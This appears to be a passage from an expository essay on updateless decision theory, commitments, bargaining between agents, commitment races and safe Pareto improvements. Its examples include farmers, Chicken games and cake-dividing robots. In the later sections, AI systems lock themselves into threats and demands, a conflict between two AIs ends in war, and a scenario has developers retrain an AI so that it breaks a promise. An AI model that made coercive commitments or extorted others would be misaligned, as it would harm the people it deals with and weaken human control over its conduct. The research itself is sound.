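A defender of UDT can reply that the agent has no better standard than its prior, which is the most accurate description of the world it was able to give. The agent departs from what looks best in its present situation only when it has a reason in its prior to do so, and ignoring Lizard World would mean ignoring something it thought might be true.

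Demski attributes this reply to an imaginary critic, who adds that an agent will always rate its own beliefs above any others. The agent has to use its own probabilities to estimate how well it would do by acting on a different set, and by its own probabilities, no other set can do better.

Demski answers that this is true only of beliefs that the agent can write out in full. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, because he has seen more, without knowing what they are. She trusts him completely about X if

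P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = y) = y

which means that if she learned that Bob gave X a probability of y, she would do so too. The critic replies that Alice then needs no new prior, since she can simply update her old one when she hears what Bob thinks. But this requires her prior to cover every set of beliefs that Bob might turn out to have. If his mind is as large as hers, there may not be room.

Demski then asks the critic which prior people should give to a very capable AI. The critic says their own. But people can't write down their own prior, so suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates and the AI could find out which is right. If the AI stayed updateless between the two, it might follow a policy that is catastrophic according to the right one. The critic agrees that the AI should learn which is right. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they too are still working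 out which prior they would endorse.

The reply is less convincing when the agent's prior left out the truth than when it gave the truth a reasonable probability. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy explains that a Bayesian agent generally has guarantees only in environments that match something in its prior. If it never occurred to the farmer that two neighbouring fields might drain differently, she never gave that possibility a probability, so trusting her prior doesn't help her decide what to do when somebody mentions drainage.

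### Reopening a policy when a new possibility comes to mind

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) addresses that case. It uses the term "awareness growth" for when an agent thinks of a possibility it had never considered. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent had no probability for the new possibility that it could revise. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its policy. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best by that prior.

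Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver, a predictor, moves first, after perfectly forecasting how the other, Alice, will respond. Alice loses 10 if they crash, 1 if he drives on and she swerves, and nothing if he swerves and she drives on.

A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that Alice won't, and dares if he foresees that she will swerve. So if she knows that he is normal, her best policy is never to swerve. But the predictor might be "crazy", meaning that he dares whatever he foresees. Such a predictor could still be rational, since he may have unusual preferences or may have committed earlier to some idea of fairness that Alice hasn't thought of.

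Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice never swerves, she loses nothing to a normal predictor and 10 to a crazy one, so her expected payoff is −10p. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both kinds will dare, so she always gets −1.

| Prior probability that the predictor is crazy | Never swerve | Swerve if he dares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 |
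| 0.10 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1 |

Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She decides never to swerve and expects the predictor to give way. He dares instead, and she then realizes for the first time that he might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she drives on, but if she is open-minded, she asks what value p should have had at the start. Macé and colleagues give the unrealistic example of her treating the two types as equally likely. In that case, never swerving was worth −5, so she swerves.

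She is still updateless because, although she has reconsidered her prior, she doesn't use the predictor's move as evidence when she chooses her policy. If she decides that p should have been 0.05, never swerving remains the best policy and she drives on. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved. Since this one hasn't, she can infer that it is crazy and that they are about to crash.

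A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. He will dare if he foresees that seeing him dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then loses 1, whereas he would have swerved if she had stayed closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't both avoid this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy that is best in advance according to its revised prior.

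The reason is that both kinds of predictor dare, so Alice has to respond to them in the same way. By swerving she saves 9 if he is crazy, because she loses 1 instead of 10, but she loses 1 that she could have kept if he is normal. Swerving is the better policy in advance if

9p > 1 − p

which again means that p is above 1/10. To be unexploitable, she has to do as well against the normal predictor as she did before she thought of the crazy one, however likely the crazy one is. So whenever p is above 1/10, she must give up one of the two. Macé and colleagues define a version of open-mindedness for each choice and prefer the one that is best in advance. They think the other gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation.

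Several readers objected that a commitment loses much of its value if the agent can revoke it. One imagined a blackmailer who learns that his victim is open-minded. She won't update on his threat, but the threat will make her aware of people like him, and then she will give in. The reply was that she is no worse off than if she had been aware of such people from the start, because she would then have wanted to give in and the blackmailer would have taken advantage of that too. This reply is fair if she is compared with an agent who had thought of everything. But against a normal predictor, the agent who had thought of less would have done better.

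It is also hard to say what the new prior should be. One suggestion is to keep the old ratios, so that if drought seemed twice as likely as blight before the farmer thought of drainage, it still does. But the new possibility may change this ratio. If her field drains well, drought may be a much more serious threat than she had assumed. Reserving some probability for things it hasn't thought of may make the agent more careful about committing itself, but once it thinks of something specific, it still has to choose between its old prior and a new one.

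### What reopening would do to a deal

Suppose that the first farmer's barn is full, she hasn't shared yet, and somebody mentions drainage. If she is open-minded, she asks what chance of failure she should have started with. If the answer is 10%, she keeps her crop, because having no deal was worth 9 and the deal was worth only 7.07. If the answer is 40%, having no deal was worth only 6, so she shares. Learning that she misjudged the risk may therefore release her from the deal, but her full barn is irrelevant in both cases.

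A smaller deal could have suited both farmers even if her chance of failure was only 10%. She would have accepted any deal that left her with a sure income of more than 81. Her neighbour would then have been sure of up to 19, which is worth 4.36 to him, compared with an expected value of 1 without a deal. A discovery like this might be a reason to renegotiate the deal rather than abandon it, if there were still time.

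The farmers' deal fails after a fairly modest change to the prior, but it takes a much larger change to undo the hitchhiker's. In town, it might occur to him for the first time that some drivers rescue everybody, whether or not they expect to be paid. Let k be the probability he should have assigned to meeting such a driver, and assume that any other driver reads him perfectly. Paying was worth 999,000 and not paying was worth 1,000,000 × k, so he is released from the deal only if k is above 0.999. A deal that was very good in advance will survive most changes to the prior.

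The counterparty may be able to live with some reopening. Suppose that the neighbour thinks there is a chance r that, if the first farmer's crop is good, she will think of something that releases her. He gets 7.07 if his own crop is good and he shares it. If it fails, he gets 7.07 with probability 1 − r and otherwise nothing. His expected utility is therefore

7.07 − 3.54 × r

which is more than the 5 he would have without a deal as long as r is below about 0.59. At r = 0.1, the deal is still worth 6.72 to him.

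But he also has to tell an honest change of mind from an excuse. An updateful farmer with a full barn would want to conclude that her field had always drained well. If he can't tell her apart from an open-minded farmer who really has discovered this, he will have to treat every new consideration as a likely excuse.

### Letting the hypotheses bargain

A different kind of proposal keeps all the hypotheses in the prior but limits how much the agent can give up under any one of them to gain under the others. Demski's 2024 essay gives a rough version. Suppose you start with $500, and Omega will visit you five times and ask for $100 each time, based on the same coin toss. You multiply the amounts you would end up with under heads and under tails, instead of averaging them.

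| Number of times you would pay | Money left if you are the one who pays | Money if the coin had landed the other way | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 50,500 | 0 |

The best policy by this rule is to pay twice. The economist John Nash proposed maximising a product of this kind to solve bargaining problems. Here, it prevents the agent in one outcome of the coin flip from taking everything from the agent in the other.

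Demski's follow-up, *Geometric UDT* (2025), makes the proposal more definite. Its main example is an AI that has to find out whether people value rainbows or puppies, which its designers think are equally likely. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The AI will be able to tell which one people value within seconds of being switched on.

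| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make whichever people don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make whichever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The last policy is the best, so an updateless AI finds out what people value and provides it. But this depends on each hypothesis assigning value only to what happens in the world where it is true. Demski calls a hypothesis a "nosy neighbour" if it also assigns value to what happens in worlds where it is false. For example, a person who values puppies might want puppies to exist even in a world where people valued rainbows. If both hypotheses weight the two worlds equally, the values in the table change.

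| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make whichever people don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make whichever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Now an updateless AI always makes rainbows. It can see perfectly well that people value puppies and it makes rainbows anyway, much as the agent on Earth obeys the lizards. Demski doesn't want to rule out nosy hypotheses, because human values may really be like this. (A commenter remarked that people who cared only about their own world wouldn't mind if everyone around them was being tortured.)

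Geometric UDT starts from a fallback, π_b, which is the policy an updateful agent would follow. For each hypothesis H, it works out how much better policy π would be than the fallback if H were true, and it chooses the policy with the largest product of these gains:

π* = the policy π with the highest Π [E(U | H, π) − E(U | H, π_b)]

where the large Π multiplies together the gains for all the hypotheses. Another version raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, so that likelier hypotheses count for more. The rule also needs a condition that no hypothesis may lose, since, as one commenter noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number.

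In the second table, the fallback is to make whichever thing people value, which is worth 100 or 90. Always making rainbows would gain 100 under one hypothesis and lose 90 under the other, so the rule excludes it. No policy is better than the fallback under both hypotheses, so the AI can stay with it. The rule gives the same rating to making whichever thing people don't value, so it needs a tie-break. If both hypotheses favoured some policies over the fallback, the AI would choose among them and do better than an updateful AI.

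The product causes trouble when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose a third hypothesis says people hate rainbows exactly as much as the first says they love them. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so the best both can do is break even. Each then contributes a factor of 0, which makes the product 0 even if the AI makes many more puppies without a loss to either. The rule can't distinguish this improvement from the fallback. With a very broad range of hypotheses, every one might have an exact opposite, and then no policy would count as an improvement. Demski suggests that the bargain might have to include only a subset of hypotheses that almost certainly contains the true human values.

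A more basic objection is that the AI should always make rainbows. One commenter argued that if people would want the same amount of either thing in both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world it is, and rainbows are cheaper. Demski agrees if the even split accurately describes what people want. But if people have definite values and don't know what they are, he thinks the AI should protect those values, whatever they turn out to be, because always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who in fact valued puppies.

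He also argues that people can know that Geometric UDT serves their true values better. That is right compared with an updateful AI, which the bargain can only improve on, but not compared with always making rainbows, which would give people who value rainbows 200 instead of 100. In the example, Geometric UDT has an expected value of 95, compared with 100 for always making rainbows, but it avoids an even chance of 0. People often buy insurance on such terms, but utilities are supposed to include any dislike of risk already. The commenter's objection therefore stands for anyone who accepts expected utility and the numbers in the table.

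The rule also gives an unwelcome answer about the lucky farmer. If her two hypotheses are that her crop is good and that it has failed, the deal loses 2.93 under the first, so the rule rejects it. An agent following the rule would also refuse to pay Omega in an ordinary counterfactual mugging, whereas under the first bargaining sketch it would pay twice in five visits. The sketch measured gains relative to having no money at all, while Geometric UDT measures them relative to what an updateful agent would have. But the hitchhiker would pay, since he is better off than he would be under the fallback. Gauthier's test gave the same verdicts for much the same reason, since both tests require the agent to be better off in the situation where it has to pay.

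The farmer does better if her hypotheses are about the risk rather than the harvest. If she thinks her chance of failure was equally likely to have been 50% or 40%, she gains 2.07 from the deal under the first hypothesis and 1.07 under the second, so she shares even with a full barn. If the second figure is 10% instead, she loses 1.93 under that hypothesis and refuses. A plain updateless farmer would still keep the deal, but only narrowly, because she averages 7.07 with it and 7 without it. Geometric UDT would then favour a much smaller deal. If her neighbour would match any gift, the product of her gains under the two hypotheses is largest when whoever has the good crop hands over about 2 instead of 50.

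## What happens when both sides can commit?

Demski's bargain was between hypotheses inside one agent's prior. Two people with different priors can also bargain, and they may build or instruct a single machine to act for both of them. If the machine will do whatever they agreed, neither has to trust the other to keep the deal, but they still have to decide what its instructions should be.

### One machine with two owners

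The machine could maximise a weighted sum of its owners' utilities, with fixed weights. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this method if the owners have the same beliefs, but *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that it goes wrong if their beliefs differ.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. Each owner judges policies by her or his own prior. Write E₁(U₁; π) for what the first owner expects from policy π, and E₂(U₂; π) for what the second expects. If the machine may also pick between policies at random, the pairs of expectations it can offer form a shape without dents, and every point on the outer edge of such a shape maximises some weighted sum. So a Pareto-optimal policy maximises

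w₁ × E₁(U₁; π) + w₂ × E₂(U₂; π)

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. Each expectation is itself a sum over the things the machine might observe, so the total is

Σ [w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(U₁ | o, π(o)) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(U₂ | o, π(o))]

As with the walker's umbrella, the action after each observation appears in only one term, and the machine can maximise each term separately. After observing o, it therefore acts as if the owners' weights were w₁ × P₁(o) and w₂ × P₂(o), rescaled to add up to 1. An owner gains weight if she thought the observation likelier than the other owner did. (Critch's full theorem also covers a machine that acts many times and affects what it sees later.)

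Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.2. If it rains, their weights become 0.9/1.1 and 0.2/1.1, or about 0.82 and 0.18. If it stays dry, they become about 0.11 and 0.89. If Alice and Bob each keep the same probability of rain for the day after, whatever happens tomorrow, a second day of rain raises Alice's weight to about 0.95, while a dry day after the rainy one lowers it to 0.36.

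In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Critch has them disagree about the cake's colour, but the example would work equally well if they disagreed about the weather, which neither of them cares about.

| The robot's instructions | Alice expects | Bob expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always halve the cake | 20 | 20 |
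| All to Alice if it rains, all to Bob if it doesn't | 27 | 24 |
| Always give it to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Always give it to Bob | 0 | 30 |

With fixed equal weights, the robot halves the cake whatever the weather, because halving scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15. With shifting weights, the robot gives Alice the whole cake after rain, because that scores 0.82 × 30, or about 24.5. Both owners prefer the shifting weights in advance. No other fixed weights would make both owners better off than halving does. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, she always gets the cake, and if it is below 1/3, Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to the favoured owner, so the other owner can't expect more than 20.

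The policy in effect settles a bet between the machine's two owners. If a machine's policy leaves out such a bet, both owners would prefer a policy that includes it.

### The owner who lost the bet

Then it rains, and Bob gets no cake. He agrees that it's raining, and he would now like the robot to halve the cake. Given his beliefs, he wasn't wrong to accept the deal, since it offered him an expected 24 instead of 20 and he thought the chance of rain was only one in five. But like the lucky farmer, he ended up with the outcome in which the deal requires him to give something up.

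Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that such contracts may be easier to negotiate, provided that the parties will still uphold them once the bets are settled. In their model, the owners have no control over the machine after they start it, but real owners can usually turn theirs off. If Bob would force the robot to halve the cake after rain but would keep all of it on a dry day, Alice expects only 0.9 × 20 = 18. This is less than the 20 she would get from an even split in any weather, so she refuses the deal and they split the cake evenly.

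Bob also has a better excuse than the farmer. If the true chance of rain is p, the bet is worth 30 × p to Alice and 30 × (1 − p) to Bob. These add up to 30, but two half cakes are worth 40, so whatever p is, at least one of them would have done better with half a cake. Both farmers expected to gain from their deal using the same probabilities, whereas both owners want this bet only because they disagree about the chance of rain.

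Alice's eagerness to bet on rain is some evidence of rain, so one might expect her and Bob to compare beliefs first. Critch assumes that they have already done this, and that each knows what the other believes and neither wants to change their mind. If that assumption fails, he suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) separates regretting how a deal turned out, as the loser of any bet does, from having made a mistake in accepting it. To deal with mistakes, the parties could add a clause that voids the deal if an agreed AI model later finds that one of them badly misjudged the terms, given what anyone could have known at the time of the deal. Such a clause wouldn't release Bob just because it rained, but it might if he had misread the weather forecast.

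Forethought is mainly concerned with deals more like the farmers'. Two great powers each have an even chance of winning control of 10,000 units of future resources, and the loser will be left with 1. If each values resources by their logarithm, the gamble is worth the same to each as a certain 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. Once one power is clearly ahead, it will no longer want to share, and no court can force it to. Forethought suggests that each could hand some decisions to AI systems that would punish a breach even when doing so had become pointless.

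### The same ability makes threats work

An agent that keeps its word even when it gains nothing by doing so can carry out threats as well as keep deals. Suppose the first farmer can dam the stream, which would cost her 10 and her neighbour 60, and she demands 30 for leaving it alone. If he refuses, she gains nothing by damming it and still loses 10. An updateful farmer wouldn't go through with it, so he can safely ignore her threat, for the same reason that he can't rely on her to share a good crop.

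Now suppose she can commit herself to damming the stream if he refuses. If he pays with probability q, the threat is worth

30 × q − 10 × (1 − q)

to her, which is positive if q is above 1/4. Once she has committed herself and shown him, he loses 30 by paying and 60 by refusing, so an updateful neighbour pays. If she had known that he would refuse regardless, she would have had no reason to threaten him.

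Under Gauthier's test, an agent doesn't have to carry out a failed threat, but the lucky farmer can also break her deal. Agents bound to whatever policy was best in advance would keep the good deal but might also carry out the threat.

Threats can affect even Alice and Bob's robot. Critch's theorem doesn't determine their starting weights, and even "always give it to Alice" is Pareto optimal. So they have to bargain over the weights, and each does better with a good alternative to an agreement, or by pretending to have one. Critch also warns that if others can copy or simulate the machine, its owners might unwittingly give it a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

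### Racing to commit

If commitments work, it helps to make them before the other side does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents who look only at the consequences of their acts and ignore how a situation arose. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any threat that is credible enough. If two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other will then swerve.

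Committing "first" here means committing without having taken account of the other agent's commitment, even if that happens later in time. An agent that works out what its rival has committed to will adapt to it, so an agent may do best to commit before thinking much about its rival. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, perhaps long before the agent knows enough to make them well.

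When both sides can commit, each may do so without knowing what the other has committed to. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Neither can immediately see what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand.

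Suppose that they get nothing if both lock in, that an AI which hasn't locked in will settle for the remaining 40, and that they split the resource evenly if neither locks in. If an AI thinks its rival will lock in with probability x, it compares

lock in: 60 × (1 − x)

wait: 40 × x + 50 × (1 − x)

and it locks in if x is below 1/5. If each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other will do it, both do it and both get nothing. Neither has reasoned badly from its own estimate. They could instead demand 60% "unless you have made the same demand", but each may fear that a rival who saw this escape clause would simply demand more.

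In Kokotajlo's own example, neither side is greedy. Two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different standard formula for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

People also make threats, but they seldom end up like this. Kokotajlo argues that this is because people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but luckily she had no way to commit to doing it.

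### An agent that doesn't give in

One reply is that races to commit occur only between agents that yield to whoever commits first, and that a well-designed agent wouldn't yield. Suppose a man and a woman will get $10 if they can agree how to divide it. He has committed to demanding $6, and she thinks $5 is fair. She can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that he expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5. If he demanded $9, she would accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. He therefore gains nothing by demanding more than half, however early he commits.

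Responding this way to a demand of $6 gets her about $3.33 on average, less than the $4 she would get by accepting. But if he can foresee her response, he has no reason to demand $6.

The method works less well if he honestly thinks $6 is fair, perhaps because he did more of the work. He isn't trying to exploit her, and knowing her policy may not change his mind. About one time in six, they fail to agree and lose the whole $10. If he also punishes people whose idea of fairness is too far from his own, they will fail to agree more often.

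According to Soto, Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent agents would surely be clever enough to avoid such disasters. Soto agrees that it is usually wise to expect them to solve problems that look impossible to us. But he argues that they have to think about one another to coordinate, and an agent's prior may lead it to expect that thinking further would weaken its bargaining position. Being cleverer doesn't remove that reason to stop. Sticking to its own idea of fairness also helps an agent only if the other side is likely to adapt, and the other side may be hoping that the agent will adapt instead. Soto allows that agents who start out confident enough in each other will coordinate. So the outcome depends on their priors, and nobody knows what priors such agents will have.

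His argument shows that refusing to be bullied is itself an early commitment, and that two agents can make it in incompatible ways, as Kokotajlo's two AIs did, but it doesn't show that commitment races are likely.

### Making conflict cheaper without changing who wins

If agents can't agree on what is fair, they might still agree to make their disagreements less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how they will bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who send representatives to play on their behalf. The people jointly tell their representatives to consider only some of the available options and to value the outcomes differently than the people themselves do.

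Reducing the harm from conflict can leave both sides worse off. In one game of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, she gets 1 and the other gets 5. A driver does better by driving straight if she thinks the probability that the other will do so is below 1/6. If the cars are padded so that each driver gets −2 in a crash, that threshold rises to 2/5. If each driver goes straight just often enough to leave the other indifferent, the padding raises the crash rate from about 3% of games to 16% and lowers each driver's expected payoff from 2.67 to 2.2.

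Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how to avoid this in a game with the same payoffs, except that the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and himself 0. He would never concede by default, because swerving is always better for him. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, and the drivers can transfer utility to each other. So they agree that each will first secretly write down "dare" or "swerve". They then reveal their notes and do whatever the agreement prescribes for that pair.

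| What they write (first, second) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What they actually do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays him 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays him 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays him 4 |
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |

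Every payoff v has become 0.5 × v + 2.5. Halving all of a driver's payoffs and adding the same amount to each doesn't change which gamble she prefers, so she still dares only if the other's chance of daring is below 1/6. In the balanced case above, each driver now expects 3.83 instead of 2.67. Crashing is still just as bad relative to the other outcomes, whereas the padding changed that.

The drivers don't have to agree on who would have won. If both are confident that the other will swerve, neither will accept a fixed payoff of 4, because each expects 5. Both can accept the paper game, since each outcome is at least as good for them as the one it replaces. This argument assumes that they will play both games the same way, which is reasonable for agents who respond only to payoffs, but people might well take more risks on paper than when driving.

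Without the option to concede, this method fails, because every outcome except a crash already yields the largest possible total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the drivers sell a ticket to an outsider. If both drivers write "dare", they choose one of the harmless outcomes instead of crashing and pay the ticket holder a total of 24, which leaves each driver at −9, as before. An outsider who thinks each will dare with probability 1/6 should pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the ticket, and the drivers share that price whatever happens.

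The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two other forms. In one, called a surrogate goal, an agent builds a successor that also wants to prevent something harmless, and wants this slightly more than it wants to protect what the agent really cares about. In the farmers' case, the successor might object to anyone painting a certain rock blue. If it gives in to threats to paint the rock exactly as often as it would to threats against the stream, a threatener may as well threaten the rock, and carrying out that threat does no real damage.

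The other form is renegotiation. For example, one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each keeps its demand but adds that it will fight for control without the device if the demands clash. One side may still lose badly, but everybody survives.

### Why agents might turn down an improvement

Renegotiation improves only the outcome of a clash, and an agent that expects it to soften a clash may demand more than it otherwise would. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as one reason agents might refuse to take part, even in a scheme that would make all of them better off if their demands stayed the same.

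One remedy is to offer the fallback only to a counterparty that would have made the same demands if the agent hadn't taken part. The Center calls this participation independence. It is also considering a stricter condition, that the counterparty would have made the same demands if it had known beforehand that the agent wouldn't take part. For example, an AI might demand 60% whether or not the agent joins the scheme, which meets the first condition. But if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the agent would stay out, it was counting on the scheme when it chose its demand, and it fails the second.

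In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build improvements through renegotiation between programs that can respond to each other. According to the Center, they prove that under certain conditions each agent will want to take part, and none will end up worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. One condition is that agents don't expect those who stay out to punish those who join. Another is that agents choose their programs independently, which they might not do in a race. Neither condition stops a counterparty from staying out of the scheme and bargaining harder against those who join.

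Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the Chicken example with payments, the drivers could instead add 2 to each of the first driver's payoffs and leave the second's unchanged, or do the reverse. Both schemes are safe Pareto improvements, but each driver prefers a different one, so they now disagree about how to share a gain. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games, allowing payments made improvements available far more often but also tended to make it harder to agree on one.

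The Center expects advanced AIs to use such schemes by default but worries that somebody will rule them out too soon. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, to study when agents would want to join a scheme, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where doing so is easy. It also wants to know which parts of this research AI models can do, though so far it has found them mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

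### What each side has to check

The drivers with their slips of paper can check almost everything by watching. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, favour commitments like these, where anybody observing the game can tell whether a player has broken one. If the agreement calls for a random choice, a public source of random numbers lets both sides verify that too. Courts and reputations can punish only what somebody can detect, so this makes the agreement enforceable without anybody having to know how the players decided what to write.

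A scheme that gives representatives new goals requires more, because each side has to see that the other's representative really acts on the goal it was given. That may be possible if the representative is a program, but hardly if it is a cabinet of ministers. Participation independence requires more still, because it concerns what the counterparty would have demanded in a situation that never arose. Observing the counterparty's behavior can't reveal that, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents can read each other's programs. The Center hopes that surrogate goals might avoid this problem, since the other side might only have to verify that the agent had changed its goal and left all the bargaining to its successor.

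The great powers' retaliation devices raise a similar problem. Satellites and inspectors could help verify limits on nuclear arsenals, but Forethought points out that a rival may struggle to tell what an AI enforcement system would do if its owner broke the deal. The technology that would let one side break away may also be easy to build in secret.

Better inspection isn't always safer. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that if AIs can verify each other's decision procedures, both cooperative and aggressive commitments become more credible, and so more tempting. The farmer who wants to dam the stream would be glad to let her neighbour read her code. If he would give in to a commitment he saw there, he does better not to read it, provided she knows he hasn't. But then he also can't check her promise to share her harvest.

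## What does this mean for AI agents that make agreements?

A counterparty who wants to know what a machine will do can sometimes read its code. She can also run a copy of it many times, with a full barn and with an empty one, to see how it behaves. This is better evidence than the driver in the desert gets from a man's face. But the machine's developers can change it after it makes a promise and before it keeps it. The theorem that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself doesn't cover changes made by others.

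Suppose the driver reads the stranded machine's code and sees that it would pay her the $1,000. The trip costs her $600. There is a probability r that the developers will retrain the machine before it reaches the cash machine, so that it keeps the money. She expects to collect 1,000 × (1 − r), so she makes the trip only if r is below 0.4. She could ask for more, since she breaks even at a price of

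600/(1 − r)

which is about $667 if r is 0.1 and $1,200 if r is 0.5. The machine would gladly agree to either.

A higher price doesn't help if the developers retrain the machine because the payment is due. Once the machine is safely in town, they face the same choice the hitchhiker did. If they reason as he did, they will retrain it, so r is 1 and no price is high enough. The driver therefore has to trust the developers as well as the code.

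### Promises with a stated probability

Engineers who design cooperating machines have had to decide what a promise means for an agent that learns as it acts. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, review older rules that let an agent drop its part of a joint goal if it came to think the goal wasn't worth pursuing. Under those rules, the lucky farmer could abandon the deal at once. Other engineers penalized agents for backing out. This works like leaving an ox with the miller, but the other side usually can't tell how often the agent will find it worthwhile to back out despite the penalty.

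Durfee and Singh propose that an agent keeps its promise if it follows a policy that, judged from the start, brings about the promised result with at least the promised probability. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, describe a promise by a set of target states Φ, a deadline T and a probability p. The agent must choose a policy π for which

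P_π(the state at time T is in Φ) ≥ p

It may choose whichever of these policies it likes best, and the policy can respond to anything the agent learns.

In one of Durfee and Singh's examples, a robot can open a gate for a person by flicking a switch, and each try has a 70% chance of working. At each step there is a 10% chance that a crowd will gather, which would make staying at the switch worse for the robot. To simplify, suppose the robot has time for two tries and a crowd can gather only between them.

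| What the robot does if the first try fails | Chance that the gate opens |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves | 0.7 |
| Tries again unless a crowd has gathered | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.889 |
| Always tries again | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 |

If the robot has promised a probability of 0.8, it can leave whenever it sees a crowd. If it has promised 0.9, it must stay and try again at least 52% of the time when there is a crowd, even though it would rather leave. The promised probability therefore limits how far the robot can act on what it learns.

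Even an agent that promises certainty may have some freedom. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, an agent doesn't know which of two places offers better rewards. It can move between them as it learns more, as long as it is back in the first one at the deadline.

An agent doesn't break a promise just by having bad luck. After a failed first try, the gate has at most a 0.7 chance of opening, so a robot that then insisted on a probability of 0.8 would find no plan that worked. Zhang and colleagues use a similar case to show that an agent can't always meet its original target by replanning.

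The 2017 definition protects the other side better than the 2015 one, which lets the agent make up for unreliability in bad conditions by being reliable in good ones, as long as the average is high enough. Under the 2017 definition, the agent has no probabilities for the environments it might be in, and its policy must reach p in every one of them. Suppose a crowd is either certain to gather or certain not to, and the robot doesn't know which. If it leaves whenever it sees a crowd, the gate's chance in the crowded environment is only 0.7. To keep a promise of 0.8, it must stay at least 48% of the time when it sees a crowd.

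Both definitions make the agent updateless about the promise and updateful about everything else. They don't give it a reason to keep the promise, because the designers build the requirement in. The person at the gate sees only whether it opened, so she can't tell bad luck from a broken promise unless she can inspect the robot's policy. The robot also needs a list of possible states and their probabilities, which nobody has for a chatbot that handles an office's email.

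### What language models do with their promises

Most AI agents that people now talk to are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, which tests how well models reason about such problems and which choices they favour. But a model might answer that it would pay the driver and then keep the money. To find out, researchers have to get the model to make a promise and then give it a reason to break that promise.

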